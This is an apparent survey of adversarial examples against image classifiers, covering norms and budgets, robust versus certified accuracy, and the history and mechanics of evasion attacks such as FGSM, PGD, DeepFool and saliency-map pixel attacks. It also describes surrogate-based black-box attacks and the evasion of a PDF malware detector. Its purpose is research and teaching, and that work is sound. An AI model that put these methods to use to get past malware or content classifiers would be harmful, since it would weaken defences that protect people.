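# Adversarial examples under Lp-norm limits: attacks, defences and formal verification since the first findings

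## Norms, budgets and the robustness question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts a viewer would hardly notice, and a network that had recognised the object mislabels it. Two research groups independently reported the effect in 2013, and two lines of work followed. In one, researchers search for such alterations and train networks to withstand them. In the other, they try to prove that no alteration below a stated size can change a given network's answer for a given input. Both use the same definitions, but their robustness figures for the same network can be as far apart as 73% and 1%.

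### Layers, scores and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The list passes through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In most networks studied in verification research, this function is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

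*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) works through a small network of this kind. Given the input (0, 1), a neuron with weights 4 and 1 and no bias computes 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Its neighbour, with weights 0 and −2, computes −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. These outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

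The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means the classifier's answer is correct. If a picture of a cat scores 5.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship", the margin is 1.3.

Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and its worst case would be easy to find. The scores instead follow a linear formula that changes whenever a ReLU switches between zero and non-zero. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which causes most of the difficulty in later methods.

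Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. For two classes, the common cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It is about 0.08 at a margin of 2.5 and 0.69 at a margin of zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes this gradient efficiently. The gradient describes the slope only at the current input, and it can change a short distance away if a ReLU switches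 on or off.

### Measuring a change

"Slightly" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in wide use, all from the family of Lp norms. Write δ for the change, coordinate by coordinate. Its L0 size is the number of coordinates that differ from zero. Its L2 size is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Its L∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. (L0 is a norm in name only, since doubling a change does not double the count.)

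A grey picture could be altered by changing one pixel by 0.5 or by changing a hundred pixels by 0.05 each. Both alterations have an L2 size of 0.5, but the first has an L0 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 0.5, while the second has an L0 size of 100 and an L∞ size of 0.05. An L∞ limit of 0.1 would therefore allow only the second, and an L0 limit of 10 would allow only the first.

The cap is the perturbation budget, ε, and the norm determines which perturbations it allows. For an input with two coordinates, an L2 budget allows any point in a disc around the input, and an L∞ budget allows any point in a square. With more coordinates the square becomes a box, in which each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others, which makes L∞ convenient for proofs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, covers only L∞ because the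 algorithms it compares also cover only that norm.

An L∞ budget that is small for each pixel value can still allow a large total change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 size of 1.74. Goodfellow and colleagues show that an attacker can move a weighted sum of n values by ε × w × n, where ε is the L∞ budget and w is the average size of the weights, by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value in the same image by 8/255, about 3% of its range, can move the sum by 0.96.

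### The usual settings

Most test cases come from three image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, according to *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017). The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and has a separate L2 table for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. Work on proofs tends to use smaller images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the budgets that have become standard in that work: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

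Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is then divided by 255 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can become any of the 17 whole numbers from 112 to 128. For all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of storable images within the budget can run to 3,780 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

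Nearly all the mathematics treats pixel values as continuous, although image files store them as integers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues that distances should be measured between the integer images. Treating the values as continuous doesn't invalidate a robustness proof, because a proof that covers every real value in the box also covers the integers. But it can make an attack look more effective than it is, because fractional pixel values are rounded when the image is saved and may lose their effect.

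Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them. A budget of eight such steps is well above that limit, so it needs a different justification. Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the budgets so that every image within them should keep its true label. This also explains the larger budgets for MNIST, where a pixel records little more than ink or no ink and people can easily read the digits after changes of 0.25. The choice rests on a judgement about human perception, and researchers dispute whether any Lp distance tracks what matters to people.

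### The property

Fix a network, an input x with its correct class, a norm and a budget. The network is robust at x when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, the margin m(x′) is positive.

In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) restate the robustness question as a minimisation. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin within the budget is above zero. In practice, a program compares the correct class with one wrong class at a time, so a ten-class problem becomes nine separate minimisations.

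Robustness is a property of a network at a particular input, so a network can be robust at one photograph of a cat and not at the next. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define a weaker variant, which requires only that the prediction stay the same throughout the budget, whether or not it is correct. They warn that if the model misclassifies an input, such a guarantee means only that it will also be wrong nearby. Researchers avoid this problem when they report a percentage for a test set by counting an input only if the network is both correct and robust there.

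The definition does not specify what an attacker knows, but this matters a great deal when searching for adversarial examples. Most published attacks assume the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the complete network, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as both realistic and cautious, because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. A proof of robustness covers both settings because it rules out every adversarial x′ within the budget, however an attacker might find it.

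### Bounds from above and from below

An attack is any procedure that searches for an adversarial example within the budget. M is the smallest margin within the budget, so the margin m(x′) at any point x′ the attack tries is an upper bound on M. If m(x′) is zero or negative, x′ is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. If m(x′) is positive, x′ is not a counterexample, but some untested point may still be, even after a thousand failed attempts.

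While an attack gives an upper bound on M, the smallest margin within the budget, a proof computes a lower bound B without checking points one by one. If B is positive, the network is robust at x and no attack within the budget can succeed. If B is negative, either the network has an adversarial example or the bound is too loose to prove robustness. For example, if the best attack reaches a margin of 0.3 and the best proof gives B = −0.4, M lies between −0.4 and 0.3, and it is still unknown whether the network is robust at x.

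Over a whole test set these outcomes turn into two percentages. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. Every input on which the attack merely failed to find an existing adversarial example inflates it, so it bounds the true share from above. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a program has proved robustness. It misses the inputs that are robust but resisted proof, and so bounds the true share from below. (Brau and colleagues and Croce and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the true share itself, which hardly anyone can compute.)

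The gap between the two figures depends heavily on how the network was trained. In the following table, "adversarial" means the network was trained on adversarial examples generated during training, and "certified" means it was trained on computed worst-case bounds. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. The MNIST rows come from Melis and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 rows come from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

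| Test setting (L∞) | Training | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 36.80% | 35.8% |

Attack and proof bound the true robust accuracy to within 0.02 percentage points in the second row, but in the third it could lie almost anywhere between 1% and 73%. The 1.2% counts only proofs that succeeded within a time limit, so it does not show that the network is fragile. The "about 0" for MNIST is based on even less evidence, since only the first ten images were tried, for 1,000 seconds each, and no proof finished. Croce and colleagues hold that attacks usually come much closer to the true figure than proofs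 do, especially for networks that were not trained with proof in mind, and their leaderboard omits certified figures. They may well be right, but the direct way to check is exact verification, which they say does not scale to large enough models.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack when both are measured on the same images, but it can when the images differ. De Palma ran the attack on full test sets but, to limit computation, compared certified accuracy on only the first 500 images. As a result, one TinyImageNet network has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, higher than its 32.30% accuracy under attack.

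### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network is robust. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust network robust, and complete if it can settle every question given enough time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that returns "unknown" for every input is sound. A program that tests a grid of points and declares the network robust if they all pass always reaches a verdict, but it is unsound because an adversarial example may lie between the points.

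Brau and colleagues describe a method that takes little compute and is sound but incomplete. If a network's scores never move more than K times as far as its input, with both distances measured in L2, then the margin divided by K√2 is a safe radius. With a margin of 2 and K = 1, no input change of L2 size up to 1.41 can alter the prediction. For a budget of 1.5, the method cannot certify the prediction, though the network may still be robust.

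Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Practical runs therefore have a time limit, which is 1,000 seconds per image for Mao and colleagues and 600 for De Palma. A complete verifier that reaches this limit returns "unknown", as an incomplete verifier can. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time it had, as well as on the network.

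### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work through by hand makes it possible to compare methods on equal terms. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2

One can treat the correct class as having a constant score of 2.5 and the only other class as having a score of h1 + h2. (Mao and colleagues illustrate interval arithmetic on a similar network with a single ReLU.) The input being tested is (0, 0), where both hidden neurons output zero, so the margin is 2.5. With an L∞ budget of ε = 1, each coordinate can range from −1 to 1, so the allowed inputs fill a square centred on (0, 0).

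Both z1 and z2 can be positive or negative inside that square. Such neurons are called unstable, and because of them no single linear formula gives the margin everywhere in the square. The margin is easy to compute at individual points. At (0.5, 0.5), z1 is 1 and z2 is 0, so the margin is 1.5. At (−0.5, 0.5), z1 is 0 and z2 is −1, so the margin is again 2.5. But these two checks don't show whether m is positive at the infinitely many other points of the square.

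## How adversarial perturbations were found

Spammers were altering messages to get past trained classifiers years before anyone attacked a deep network. Many early spam filters gave positive weights to words typical of spam and negative weights to words typical of ordinary mail, and blocked a message when the sum passed a threshold. Spammers lowered the sum by misspelling words with positive weights and adding words with negative ones. If a message scores 3 and the filter blocks anything above 0, adding four words with a weight of −1 each lowers the score to −1, and the advertisement still reads much as before.

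At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described how to use one learning filter to find words that would get a message past another. Dalvi and colleagues later that year, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, made evading spam filters a research problem. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) credit these researchers with the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. The attacks needed only a few well-chosen changes and left the message readable.

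A linear filter is easy to attack because its weights are the same for every message, so the best word to add is always the same. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a September 2013 conference paper that they reposted online four years later. Their attack recomputes the gradient of the classifier's score at every step. Positive scores mean malicious and negative scores mean legitimate. The attack changes a malicious input in small steps that lower the score, and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original. It continues after the score turns negative, because a defender could shift the threshold to catch an input that only just passed as legitimate.

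Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. When the detector was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, it almost always missed the malware after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who couldn't inspect the detector could train a surrogate model on 100 files labelled by it, attack the surrogate, and do almost as well.

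Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that moved each file towards known legitimate ones, and the attack worked on the networks too.

Who first found adversarial perturbations depends on what counts as the discovery. Biggio and Roli, who are parties to the dispute, object to papers that date the field from the work on deep networks. In 2013 their group claimed only that its evasion attack applied to any classifier with a differentiable score, while earlier attacks had been limited to linear classifiers and those that make one of the two class regions convex. The group repeated the claim in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). It has a good case for being first with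 gradient-based evasion and with attacks through a surrogate, but it did not require the changes to be invisible and did not test large image networks.

### The smallest change that fools a deep network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did both. Instead of fixing a budget and lowering a score, they fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For an image x, a network f and a target label t, they wanted to

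minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The label condition gives an optimiser little to work with, since the label stays constant and then jumps. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network favours label t, and c sets how heavily the size of the change r is penalised. If c is too large, r stays near zero and the label does not flip, while a c that is too small flips the label with a larger r than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c to find the largest one that still flips the label. The solver, box-constrained L-BFGS, uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and keeps every pixel within range. This procedure would find the smallest change if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so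 the result is only an upper bound on the size of that change.

Szegedy et al. tested their attack on several MNIST classifiers, on the ImageNet network AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on about 10 million YouTube images. It succeeded on every image they tried. For MNIST, they reported the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| MNIST classifier | Test error | Average distortion |
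|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.058 over 784 pixels has an L2 size of about 1.6. Fooling AlexNet took much less distortion per pixel, an average of 0.0065 over 64 photographs, which is under two of the 255 steps in an image file. The table also shows that the accurate networks were about as easy to fool as the least penalised linear classifier, so depth alone could not explain the vulnerability.

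Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made the 100-neuron network misclassify only 5% of images, even though the noise was about five times as large as the adversarial distortion that fooled it on every image. A perturbation's direction evidently affects classification much more than its size does.

The same changes also fooled networks they weren't designed for, an effect known as transfer. Examples made for the 200-neuron network fooled the 100-neuron one 20.3% of the time, and the reverse happened 6.6% of the time. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how often each model misclassifies unaltered digits. The strongly penalised linear classifier, for example, misclassified 23.8% of the examples made for the 200-neuron network, but it also misclassified 20% of unaltered digits.

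Szegedy and colleagues ran a cleaner test with two networks of the same design, each trained on a different half of the MNIST training set. Only 5.9% of the examples made for the first network fooled the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. These examples barely cross the first network's decision boundary, so many probably fall short of the second's. Enlarging the changes from 0.062 to 0.1 raised the rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. In this test, changing the training data reduced transfer more than changing the architecture did, although Yuan and colleagues, in their survey, rank transfer between architectures as harder.

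On larger models, how well adversarial examples transfer between networks depends on the attacker's goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that examples meant to cause any error at all transferred easily, while examples meant to produce a chosen wrong label almost never produced that label on another network. When the researchers crafted each example against several networks at once, a large proportion did transfer with the chosen label. Examples made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose internals the researchers could not see.

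### An early attempt at a guarantee

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much AlexNet could amplify a small change to its input. For each layer, they computed an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For a fully connected layer this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and for a convolutional layer they computed it from the Fourier transform of the filters. The ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of the layers' bounds is an upper bound for the whole network.

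The eight factors were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, leaving out the contrast-normalisation steps between some layers, is about 790,000. For K = 790,000 and a margin of 10, the safe-radius formula from the previous section (margin divided by K√2) gives a guaranteed L2 radius of about 0.000009, which is valid but too small to be useful in practice. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

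The bound is loose because it multiplies the greatest stretch of each layer, and these worst cases need not occur together. The input direction that the first layer stretches most may come out in a direction that the second layer hardly stretches. The bound also doesn't account for neurons that a ReLU has switched off, which pass nothing on. And it has to hold for every pair of inputs, including those far from the image in question.

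Most of these losses disappear on the two-input network. Its first layer stretches every direction by √2, and the step from the hidden neurons to the margin contributes another factor of √2, so the margin can change by at most twice the L2 distance. Since the margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, the safe L2 radius is 1.25. This radius is exact because the margin at (1.25, 0) is zero. But the L∞ budget of 1 includes corners at an L2 distance of √2. There the bound guarantees only that the margin is at least 2.5 − 2√2, or about −0.33, so it cannot prove the network robust on the square.

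### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that a test set never contains one, yet close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers are rare among the real numbers yet close to every one of them. Others attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, while Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear.

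Their argument builds on the weighted sum from the previous section, in which the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. The sum then shifts by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

For weights of a given average size, this shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. In the earlier colour-image example, random signs would typically shift the sum by about 0.02 instead of 0.96. This would explain why the MNIST networks tolerated so much noise.

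A deep network is not a weighted sum, but ReLUs and similar functions keep it close to linear over short distances because that makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear around the image and took the worst step for that approximation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation, whereas the L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimisation problems. For a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation, and a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten MNIST digits, the same budget gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional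 maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. Those images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget is not directly comparable with 8/255.

The method can also fail badly, as it does on the two-input network. At (0, 0), both hidden neurons are at the point where the ReLU switches on. Standard software sets the slope there to zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack returns the original input, which has a margin of 2.5. Yet (1, 0), in the same square, has a margin of 0.5. Iterated attacks, which take many smaller steps and can start from a random point, often avoid this failure.

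The linear view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the attack direction and found that the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny scattered pockets, which separately trained networks would be unlikely to share. Under the linear view, any direction that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient will produce an adversarial example if ε is large enough, and networks that learn similar weights share many such directions.

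Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explains shared mistakes by passing a maxout network's adversarial examples to two other classifiers. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near learned points, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not account for every shared mistake. They had more success in ruling out rival explanations. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group, and a model trained to represent the distribution of the digits had an error rate of 97.5%.

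A single linear step fools these networks, which is good evidence that they behave almost linearly near the data but weaker evidence about why they are vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that adding pixels increases the image's own contribution to the weighted sum as well as the perturbation's, so high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. The linear argument describes how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why training would produce weights that make them add up to a wrong answer.

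### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so a network learns both kinds. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without visibly altering the image.

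To test whether such features exist, they built a training set with labels that look wrong. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they assigned each training image a wrong label by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a frog, and perturbed the image slightly until the network gave that label. Under that rule, the new set would contain images that still looked like dogs but were labelled as frogs. They trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

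The new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations were meaningless, it should have learned to label dogs as frogs and got nearly every image wrong. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the three figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

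Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to preserve only the features that an adversarially trained network had used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not from the training procedure alone.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) attributes transfer to independently trained networks learning many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas et al. trained five architectures on adversarial images relabelled with the attack's target class. The architectures that did better on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. This is what the explanation predicts, though five architectures are a small sample.

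The journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and reproduced its result. The comments therefore mostly concern how to interpret that result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attack might have added small amounts of robust features to the images. He trained a classifier using only ten provably robust features. When trained on the randomly relabelled images, it correctly classified 23.5% of the real test set, so leakage explains a good part of that result. When trained on the images relabelled by a fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the fixed-rule images is therefore stronger evidence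 than the higher result from the randomly relabelled images.

Eric Wallace found that a network trained on another network's ordinary mistakes can also do well on the real test set. The relabelled images may therefore only pass on what the first network learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since passing on a feature would help with real photographs only if the feature was useful. That seems right, but it also means that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not adversarial examples.

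Nakkiran's objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) went further. He changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network towards a wrong label while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. These examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the network trained on them classified just 2.5% of real images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. It had learned the false labels and classified dogs as frogs, as a person taught from those images would.

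He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He then trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 altered its predictions on almost all test images. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting to mislabelled images was enough to make it vulnerable.

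Ilyas and his co-authors accepted these results. They had claimed only that useful features are one source of adversarial examples, so some would remain even if the models had no defects. Their definition of non-robust features remains in dispute. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because it implies that every data distribution has such features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one can produce them. Ilyas and his co-authors concede that their definition allows this, but a network trained on such mixtures would have failed the fixed-rule experiment.

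The existence of adversarial examples and their transfer between networks are well documented, though the rate of transfer depends heavily on how the attacker makes the examples. Their cause is less settled. Both predictive features and defects of a particular network can produce them, so *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds and calls the second "adversarial bugs". It is still unclear how many of the examples found by an ordinary attack belong to each kind. About half of those from Nakkiran's standard attack fooled a second network, but this doesn't establish the proportion, because an example can fail to transfer for reasons other than being a bug.

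## Attack experiments

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so its result depends only on the slope at the original image. Later attacks take many steps and recompute the slope after each one. Some limit the size of the change and search for the lowest margin within that limit. Others fix a wrong label and search for the smallest change that produces it, as the L-BFGS attack of 2013 did. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) divides attacks into four components: the network's Jacobian (the slope of every output with respect to every input), a loss, a saliency map that ranks the inputs by usefulness, and a norm. Two attacks on the same network that differ only in their loss can give very different results.

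### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed gradient step with a smaller step size, α, and brings the point back inside the budget each time:

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x′))).

The projection Π replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, it clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. For an L2 budget, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε.

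In the two-input network, for example, the square of allowed inputs does contain adversarial examples when the budget is ε = 1.3. PGD started at (0, 0) would never move, because the gradient there is zero, which also makes the fast gradient sign method fail. If PGD starts from (0.2, 0.1) instead, both ReLUs are on and the margin near that point is 2.5 − 2x1, so PGD changes only x1. Steps of 0.5 take x1 from 0.2 to 0.7, 1.2 and then 1.7, which the projection clips to 1.3. The margin falls from 2.1 to 1.1, 0.1 and finally −0.1, so (1.3, 0.1) is an adversarial example.

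When PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.1), both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at a margin of 2.5. The same happens throughout the left-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is below −|x2|. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points. Starts in the other three quarters all reach a margin of −0.1, so the chance that ten random starts all fail is about one in a million. For a real network, nobody can calculate this chance because the size of the flat regions is unknown.

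In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points would be, but their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

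Even so, extra effort made a difference. They attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | none | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so a paper that reported only the second row would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 3.9 percentage points.

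### DeepFool

PGD needs a budget in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how far each image lies from the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and margin m(x) = w · x + b, a formula gives the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary:

r = −m(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the shortest L2 step to the decision boundary has length equal to the score margin divided by ‖w‖₂. For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the margin, takes the step, and repeats the calculation at the new point until the label changes. With several wrong classes, it divides each class's score gap by the L2 norm of that gap's gradient and steps towards the class with the smallest result. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it. An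 L∞ version divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and moves every coordinate by that amount in the direction that lowers the margin.

If the input to the two-input network were (0.2, 0.1), the margin would be 2.1 and the slope 2. DeepFool would increase x1 by 1.05 and reach (1.25, 0.1), the nearest point on the boundary. At the actual input, (0, 0), DeepFool's formula divides by zero.

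Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors divided the L2 size of each adversarial perturbation by the L2 size of the image and averaged the results. On an MNIST network, the average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for the L-BFGS attack and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for fast gradient sign. The comparison disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, which is designed to keep the L∞ change small and was run here with a single ε large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images. DeepFool was also faster than L-BFGS, taking 110 milliseconds per MNIST image instead of more than 4 seconds.

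DeepFool is greedy, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought it usually came close. A year later, Carlini and Wagner ran it on their CIFAR-10 network, where its changes had an average L2 size of 0.85. Their own attack fooled the same network with changes averaging 0.17, so DeepFool had overestimated the distance to the decision boundary about fivefold.

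### Changing only a few pixels

Gradient steps normally change every pixel a little, which is no use under an L0 limit. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an attack that chooses which pixels to change. For each pixel, it computes how fast the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter (a) and how fast the other classes' combined score rises (b). Brightening the pixel helps if a is positive and b is negative, and the attack ranks such pixels by a × |b| in what is called a saliency map.

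Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack tests pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a score of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes all the slopes and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target label, when it reaches a limit on changed pixels, or when no pixels are left to change. On MNIST it produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784.

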